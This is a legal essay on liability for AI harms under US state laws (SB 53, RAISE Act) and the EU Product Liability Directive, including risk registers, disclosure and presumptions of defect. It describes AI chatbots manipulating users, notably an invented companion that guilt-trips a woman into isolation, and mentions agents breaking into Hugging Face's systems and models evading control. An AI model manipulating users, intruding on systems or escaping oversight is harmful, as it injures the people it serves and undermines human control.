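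California's own rule is narrower, because the state's Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that it does not apply to strict liability. A safeguard added to ChatGPT after the deaths could therefore be evidence of a defect in the state case about Adams's murder but not in the federal case about her son's suicide.

The federal rule on subsequent remedial measures covers steps taken after an accident to prevent another, and many federal courts have allowed evidence from a company's investigation of the accident even when they exclude the repair that followed. A risk register often records the finding and the repair in one row. Recording them separately would make the rule easier to apply, though the jury might still hear the finding.

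### Penalties for breaking a published framework

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, attaches penalties to what developers publish, whereas lawsuits over injuries usually come after the harm. It requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk if their annual revenue is above $500 million. The framework must explain how the developer sets and assesses its capability thresholds. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if a developer fails to publish a framework, makes materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, fails to report a serious incident or doesn't follow its own framework.

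The developer writes some of the rules it must follow. If it promises to test a model for a dangerous hacking ability before release and then skips the test, it may owe a penalty even if nobody is hurt. If it runs the test and finds the ability, it has not broken its promise and can apply its safeguards. The law penalises a developer for failing to manage a capability as promised, but does not treat the capability itself as a defect.

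New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

California's SB 53 covers only some of what belongs in a register. It defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The risk must also involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Planning and self-modelling could help a model evade control, but the law does not list persuasion.

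### Whether vague registers pay

It is much easier to show that a developer broke a promise to "test every model within 30 days" than a promise of "appropriate testing at suitable intervals." Discovery also gives developers a reason to write vaguely, because a precise forecast of harm is better evidence than a general remark about possible risks. Together, these rules could expose a careful company that writes clearly to more liability than a company that writes little.

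The penalties alone give developers little reason to write vague frameworks. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that makes $500 million, the smallest that SB 53's main duties cover, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. The law also sets a minimum for what a framework must address, and a developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. But the law leaves much of the wording to the developer, and a framework can discuss every required subject without including any numbers.

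Injury lawsuits could cost much more, and how vagueness affects that cost depends on whether writing down a risk leads the company to reduce it. Suppose each serious illness from the health coach leads to a $1 million claim. Without a clear record, the company adds no block and 60 people fall ill. Each has a 10% chance of winning, because it is hard to prove what the company knew, so the expected cost is $6 million. With a clear record, the company adds the block and only 15 people fall ill. Even if the record raises each person's chance of winning to 25%, the expected cost falls to $3.75 million. The clear record costs the company less as long as that chance stays below 40%.

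Suppose instead that the best available safeguard would only reduce the illnesses from 60 to 50. A clear record then costs more than a vague one once a plaintiff's chance of winning rises above 12%. The temptation to be vague is therefore strongest for dangers that nobody knows how to control well. These may include a model's ability to plan and to recognize when it is being tested, which are the rows of the register that outsiders would most want to read.

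Vagueness does not protect a company from claims about what it should have known. A company would find it hard to plead ignorance of a general danger that competitors and researchers have already measured. But it may know that chatbots can feed delusions and still have no way to know that a particular user is planning a murder, so the claim in National Law Review that "we couldn't have known" is no longer a winnable argument is too strong. According to Rinkerman, courts have awarded punitive damages for failing to study a product's safety despite knowing of an increased risk.

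American health care law offers one possible remedy. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, hospitals can send analyses of medical errors to approved safety organisations, and plaintiffs generally can't obtain those analyses, though they can still obtain the patient's original medical records. A similar rule for AI could protect a developer's frank forecasts while leaving test results and chat logs open to discovery. It would also make it harder for families to prove that a company had foreseen a death, so a legislature would have to decide whether franker registers justified this added difficulty.

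## Liability in the European Union

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, includes software in its definition of a product. This settles for the EU whether a chatbot is a product, which American judges have not yet decided. If a defective product injures someone, the manufacturer has to pay compensation however careful it was.

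The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) sets out its rules in articles. Its recitals help judges interpret those articles but can't create rules. One recital classes AI systems as software and treats their providers as manufacturers, even if customers only use the system through the cloud.

The same recital excludes information, such as the content of an e-book. A chatbot company might therefore argue that its model's advice is only information. In *Krone* (2021), decided under the previous directive, the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product even though its health column gave harmful advice about grated horseradish. The company's argument will probably fail for most chatbots, because a model generates its advice by running software rather than printing a fixed text as a newspaper does, and software, according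 to the recital, can cause damage "through its execution". No court has yet tested the argument under the new law.

### When the new rules apply

The directive applies to products that go on the market after 8 December 2026, a date that a correction in May 2026 changed by one day. Member states have until 9 December to pass the necessary laws, and many will probably be late. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a summer survey by the law firm Reed Smith, found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve states had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no visible progress.

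Germany's parliament has since passed its law too, on 8 October, while Austria still had only a ministry's draft on 4 December (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). People generally can't enforce a directive directly against a company, so in a country that is late in putting it into national law, an injured person has to use the existing national law. Judges must interpret that law in line with the directive as far as its wording allows.

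The 1985 rules continue to cover products already on the market. If the health-coach company launched its coach in November 2026, ordinary updates would leave it under those rules, but a substantial modification would make it a new product. Where product-safety rules set no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes the existing one or increases the risk.

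A risk register could therefore help decide which law applies. If an update unexpectedly made the coach much more persuasive, the updated coach might fall under the new directive. If the company had forecast that change in its first risk assessment, the old directive might still apply.

### The safety people are entitled to expect

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety "that a person is entitled to expect" or that EU or national law requires. Courts judge this by what the public at large may expect rather than by one user's hopes. They consider all the circumstances, including the product's design, presentation, foreseeable use and intended users.

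This standard probably leads to much the same result for the health coach as the American consumer expectations test, so a claim about the coach's advice on medicines would be stronger than one about its persuasiveness. That could change if the company advertised the coach as a neutral source of information, because users could then reasonably expect it not to pressure them at all.

Unlike most American states, the directive does not require the injured person to propose a safer design, although pointing to the missing block on medicine advice would still help. A product is not defective under the directive merely because a better one exists, so GPT-5.2's frequent refusals to promote conspiracy theories would not by themselves make its more compliant rivals defective. A later update does not prove that the earlier version was defective, but unlike the American federal rule on repairs, the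 directive does not exclude the update from evidence.

Warnings protect a manufacturer less than they might in the United States. The European Parliament and Council wrote that a company cannot avoid liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects". Foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as the predictable behaviour of children.

### New features and unexpected behaviour

One circumstance in Article 7 is the effect of a product's ability to learn or acquire new features after it goes on the market. This factor does not fit most emergent capabilities well, because a language model usually acquires them in training and its parameters stay fixed after release unless the developer updates it. An ability that users discover six months after release was already present at release, so a court would treat it as one of the product's original characteristics. The factor fits better when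 a chatbot builds up a memory of its user, or when an update gives it new tools.

A recital on this factor goes further. Under it, a company whose product can by design "develop unexpected behaviour" is still responsible if that behaviour hurts someone. Read broadly, this means the injured person would need to show only that the behaviour was unexpected and harmful. A narrower reading is that the product must still be defective, but the manufacturer can't avoid liability by arguing that it didn't expect the behaviour.

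The narrow reading is more convincing, because Article 10 requires the injured person to prove a defect and a recital can't remove that requirement. Even the broad reading concerns behaviour, so nobody would have a claim over a model that could deceive people but never did. In risk-register terms, the recital is about a harmful propensity more than a capability.

A developer therefore needs to show that nobody could have discovered the defect. It gains little by showing that nobody intended the ability, that the ability appeared earlier than expected or that the specification left it out.

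### Which harms count

The directive covers death and personal injury, damage to private property, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. Personal injury includes medically recognised damage to psychological health. The table applies these categories to harms like those in the earlier examples, assuming the product was defective and caused the harm.

| Harm | Covered? | Reason |
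|---|---|---|
| A user stops a heart medicine on a coach's advice and has a heart attack | Yes | Personal injury |
| A user becomes dependent on a companion app and develops depression | Yes | Medically recognised psychological harm |
| A user feels manipulated but has no medical condition | No | No recognised injury |
| A chatbot talks a pensioner into a worthless investment | No | Purely financial loss |
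| An agent deletes the only copies of someone's family photos | Yes | Destruction of private data |
| An agent deletes a company's backups | No | Professional data |
| A truthful chatbot changes the result of a referendum | No | No damage of a listed kind |

Under the directive, only natural persons can claim for their own losses, although heirs, insurers and representatives can bring claims on their behalf. Relatives who suffer because of someone else's injury can claim if national law allows it. A hospital would need another legal basis to claim for damage an AI agent did to its network. The directive therefore covers some harms from planning and persuasion but excludes many of the harms that companies' capability thresholds target, such as attacks on businesses and interference in elections.

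National law can't cap the compensation. Injured people generally have three years to sue from when they learn, or should have learned, about the damage, the defect and who is liable. The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if an injury is slow to appear.

### Who pays when a reseller misuses the model

Calling persuasion a misuse risk gives the model's developer limited protection. The reseller that puts its own brand on the AI coach and the company that made the model inside it both count as manufacturers. If the model is a defective component, the injured person can recover full damages from either company. Neither a third party's wrongdoing nor a contract with the reseller reduces that amount, although the company that pays can try to recover money from the other.

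The developer is liable only if the model was defective. In the 12 cases a year in which the dishonest reseller told the coach to turn users against their medicines, the developer could use a defence available to component makers and blame the design of the reseller's product. The user would reply that people are entitled to expect a health model to refuse such an instruction. The case would probably depend on how readily the model misled people when told to.

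The directive exempts free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. A researcher who publishes a model as a hobby is exempt, but a company that builds the model into a paid health coach takes on the liability. The exemption may not cover a company that publishes a model's weights to attract customers, because supplying a product can be a commercial activity even when the product is free.

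### Obtaining the records

Before a court orders a company to disclose evidence, the injured person must present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court then limits disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. A user harmed by manipulation might get the register's rows on manipulation and the related tests, but probably not the rows on biological weapons. The company can also request the user's evidence, such as medical records or conversations with other chatbots.

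Disclosure can require a company to create documents by compiling or classifying evidence it already has. If the health-coach company kept test results in one department and complaints in another, a court could require a readable summary of both. A company therefore gains less by not keeping a clear register, though it does not have to run new tests. Reed Smith also warns that many member states do not protect communications with in-house lawyers, so a company might have to disclose its discussions with them about whether to write "defect" or "risk source".

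Another reason companies gain less from vague records in Europe is that liability there does not depend on what they knew. In the earlier American example, a clear record could cost the company more than it saved if the safeguard cut illnesses only from 60 to 50. Suppose a European user has a 25% chance of winning with or without the record, because the test concerns the product's safety. At €1 million a claim, the safeguard reduces the expected cost from €15 million to €12.5 million. Vagueness still has some advantage, because a detailed record can help a user prove the defect.

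### When a court presumes a defect

The injured person normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. A court presumes the defect if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence, the product does not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, or the product obviously malfunctions in ordinary use. If the defect is established and the damage is typical of it, the court also presumes causation.

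A further presumption, written with complex technology in mind, applies if proof would be excessively difficult despite disclosure and the injured person shows that a defect, a causal link or both are likely. The recitals mention machine learning and claims that would require someone to explain an AI system's inner workings. The injured person does not have to explain why the system is hard to understand.

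Allowing courts to presume defect and causation when each is likely could make a large difference, because national courts often require a high degree of probability. Suppose the evidence makes it 60% likely that a chatbot was defective and, if it was, 60% likely that the defect caused the user's illness. The chance that both are true is only 36%. A court that considered each likely could still presume both, and the user would win unless the company rebutted one of them.

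A company could object that the presumption would make it pay for illnesses it probably did not cause. The reply is that the company, unlike the user, has the logs, model and expertise needed to rebut it. This reply is strongest when the company could have kept useful records, and weaker when nobody understands the model well enough to prove anything.

The threshold may also vary between countries. Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", although the directive does not clearly allow such wording.

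### Defects nobody could have discovered

Under the development-risk defence, a manufacturer avoids liability if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. Izquierdo Grau, in *Development risks defence in the digital age*, describes the defence as one of the pillars of product liability law. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, so a company can't rely on its own ignorance. A company's mistaken forecast that its model would not manipulate people would be weak evidence if another laboratory had published a test that would have detected the manipulation.

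Manufacturers have a separate defence if a defect probably arose after the product went on the market. They lose that defence if the defect was caused by software, an update or a missing safety update that was still within their control. A manufacturer controls a product for as long as it can supply updates, which for a cloud-based model usually means as long as the model is in service.

A manufacturer that keeps control of a product after launch can still use the development-risk defence, but it can lose that defence once the defect becomes discoverable. Suppose a company launches a model in January and keeps control of it, researchers publish a way to detect a dangerous tendency in June, and the model injures someone in September. Article 11 refers to knowledge at launch "or" while the manufacturer controls the product, which might let the company rely on what people knew in January. The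 corresponding recital mentions only the period of control. Taking the June research into account makes more sense, because the company had three months to act on it, but the wording leaves room for dispute.

Member states can also restrict the defence. According to Reed Smith, Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany will keep it except for genetic engineering products. A state could introduce a new exclusion for a specific category of products, perhaps AI systems, if it could justify the exclusion as proportionate and in the public interest.

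### A claim over manipulation

Suppose a company launches a general-purpose chatbot in Germany in January 2027. A woman talks to it every night for seven months. When she tries to end a conversation, the chatbot sometimes makes her feel guilty or tells her that her friends will let her down. She stops seeing them, and a psychiatrist diagnoses depression. She needs therapy and misses four months of work.

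The company has signed the EU Code of Practice, which lists the ability to manipulate among possible sources of systemic risk. The company recorded that its chatbot used manipulative tactics in 9% of its replies in early tests, without being instructed to. Further training cut this to 3%. The company accepted the remaining risk and promised to monitor it. The case and its figures are invented.

The woman's harm qualifies as damage because a doctor has diagnosed a recognised condition. She can claim therapy costs, lost earnings and, as far as German law allows, compensation for suffering. If the company is based outside the EU, she can also sue its importer or authorised representative.

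Her next step is to ask for the company's records. The chat logs and diagnosis should be enough to make her claim plausible. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that signatories must allocate responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and checking systemic risks, and describe this allocation in their safety frameworks. The Code gives her no right to the company's documents, but she could use that description to identify the departments likely to hold the tests and complaints.

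The words "risk source" will not prove a defect. The company can answer that every signatory must consider harmful manipulation, so the entry shows only that it followed the Code. It can add that it was thinking about election campaigns, not lonely users. That second point would matter less in the EU than in an American dispute about notice, because the EU claimant does not have to prove what the company knew.

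The 3% is much more useful to her because it describes what the chatbot does without instructions. If the chatbot wrote 40 replies a night for 210 nights, she would have received about 250 manipulative ones. She can argue that the public does not expect this from an assistant, particularly one the company presents as a companion. The company can argue that the tactics were mild, that the public can't expect a rate of zero, and that the fall from 9% shows its safeguard worked. The company's diligence is not in itself a defence, but the results of that diligence are relevant to how safe the product was.

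She also has to connect the replies to her illness. Depression has many causes, and the company may point to a bereavement or an earlier episode. If courts have seen few similar cases, she will have difficulty showing that depression is typical of this defect. The presumption for complex cases is probably her best route. The company's monitoring could help either side, depending on whether heavy users who received more manipulative replies became ill more often.

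The development-risk defence looks weak, since the company found the tendency in its own test. Its best argument would be that the test covered only short conversations and that nobody could have discovered what happened over seven months. If other researchers had simulated longer conversations, she could cite their work in reply. She could also argue that complaints revealed the problem while the company still controlled the model. She has a good case on the defect and a less certain one on causation. Her case on the defect would be much weaker if the record had shown only that the chatbot could manipulate people when told to.

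### Whether breaking the AI Act proves a defect

A breach of the EU's AI Act could help an injured person in two ways. Under Article 7 of the Product Liability Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that EU law requires. A court also presumes a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the person suffered. Each duty in the AI Act therefore has to be checked separately to see whether it is a safety requirement and what damage it is meant to prevent.

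The Act's ban on harmful manipulation fits best, because it exists partly to protect people from this kind of injury. But to show a breach, she would have to prove much of what the product claim already requires, including that the techniques caused or were likely to cause significant harm.

*EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) states that the duty to tell people they are talking to an AI system has applied since August 2026. If the company broke this duty, that would help her only if the rule protects people against this kind of depression. She might have an argument if she had believed a human was writing to her, but not if she always knew it was a machine.

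The duties to assess and reduce systemic risk are harder to use. They protect public health, among other things, but concern harm on a large scale. A court could decide that one user's depression is outside their purpose, or that it is an example of the large-scale harm caused when a manipulative model reaches millions of people. The Code is voluntary, so breaking a commitment does not automatically breach mandatory law, though it may be evidence of a breach.

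The EU has postponed the main group of stricter duties for high-risk uses under the AI Act until December 2027, so they will not help someone injured earlier that year. Many general chatbots would fall outside these duties anyway. Complying with the Act would not guarantee a company protection from liability, because compliance is a defence only if the legal requirement itself caused the defect.

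### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. It would have helped people bring fault-based claims over AI by giving them access to evidence and easing the burden of proof. Such claims now depend on each country's rules.

The gap follows from the limits of the product directive, under which purely financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy do not by themselves support a claim. A jobseeker rejected by a biased system, or a pensioner persuaded by a chatbot to give up their savings, would have to sue under another law and might have to prove how the system worked without the new presumptions. The same applies to a patient who blames a clinic for using a sound product badly. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discussed these gaps with Brando Benifei, a Socialist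 member of the European Parliament, including the difficulty of assigning responsibility among the companies that build, adapt and use a system.

The Parliament debated the subject in October 2026. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members asked for a new liability law. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak compared AI to an exploding phone charger, whose manufacturer has to pay. The new product directive already treats an AI system that injures someone much as it treats the charger, so the comparison is less apt than it sounds.

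Van Sparrentak's request for a law that covers testing and development addresses a clearer gap, because a manufacturer is not liable under the product directive if it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during the summer. As a company, Hugging Face could not have claimed under the directive even if the model had been on sale.

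Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. The Act may well prevent some injuries, and another law would add to companies' costs. But the Act mainly provides for supervision and fines, which do not compensate the person who was hurt.
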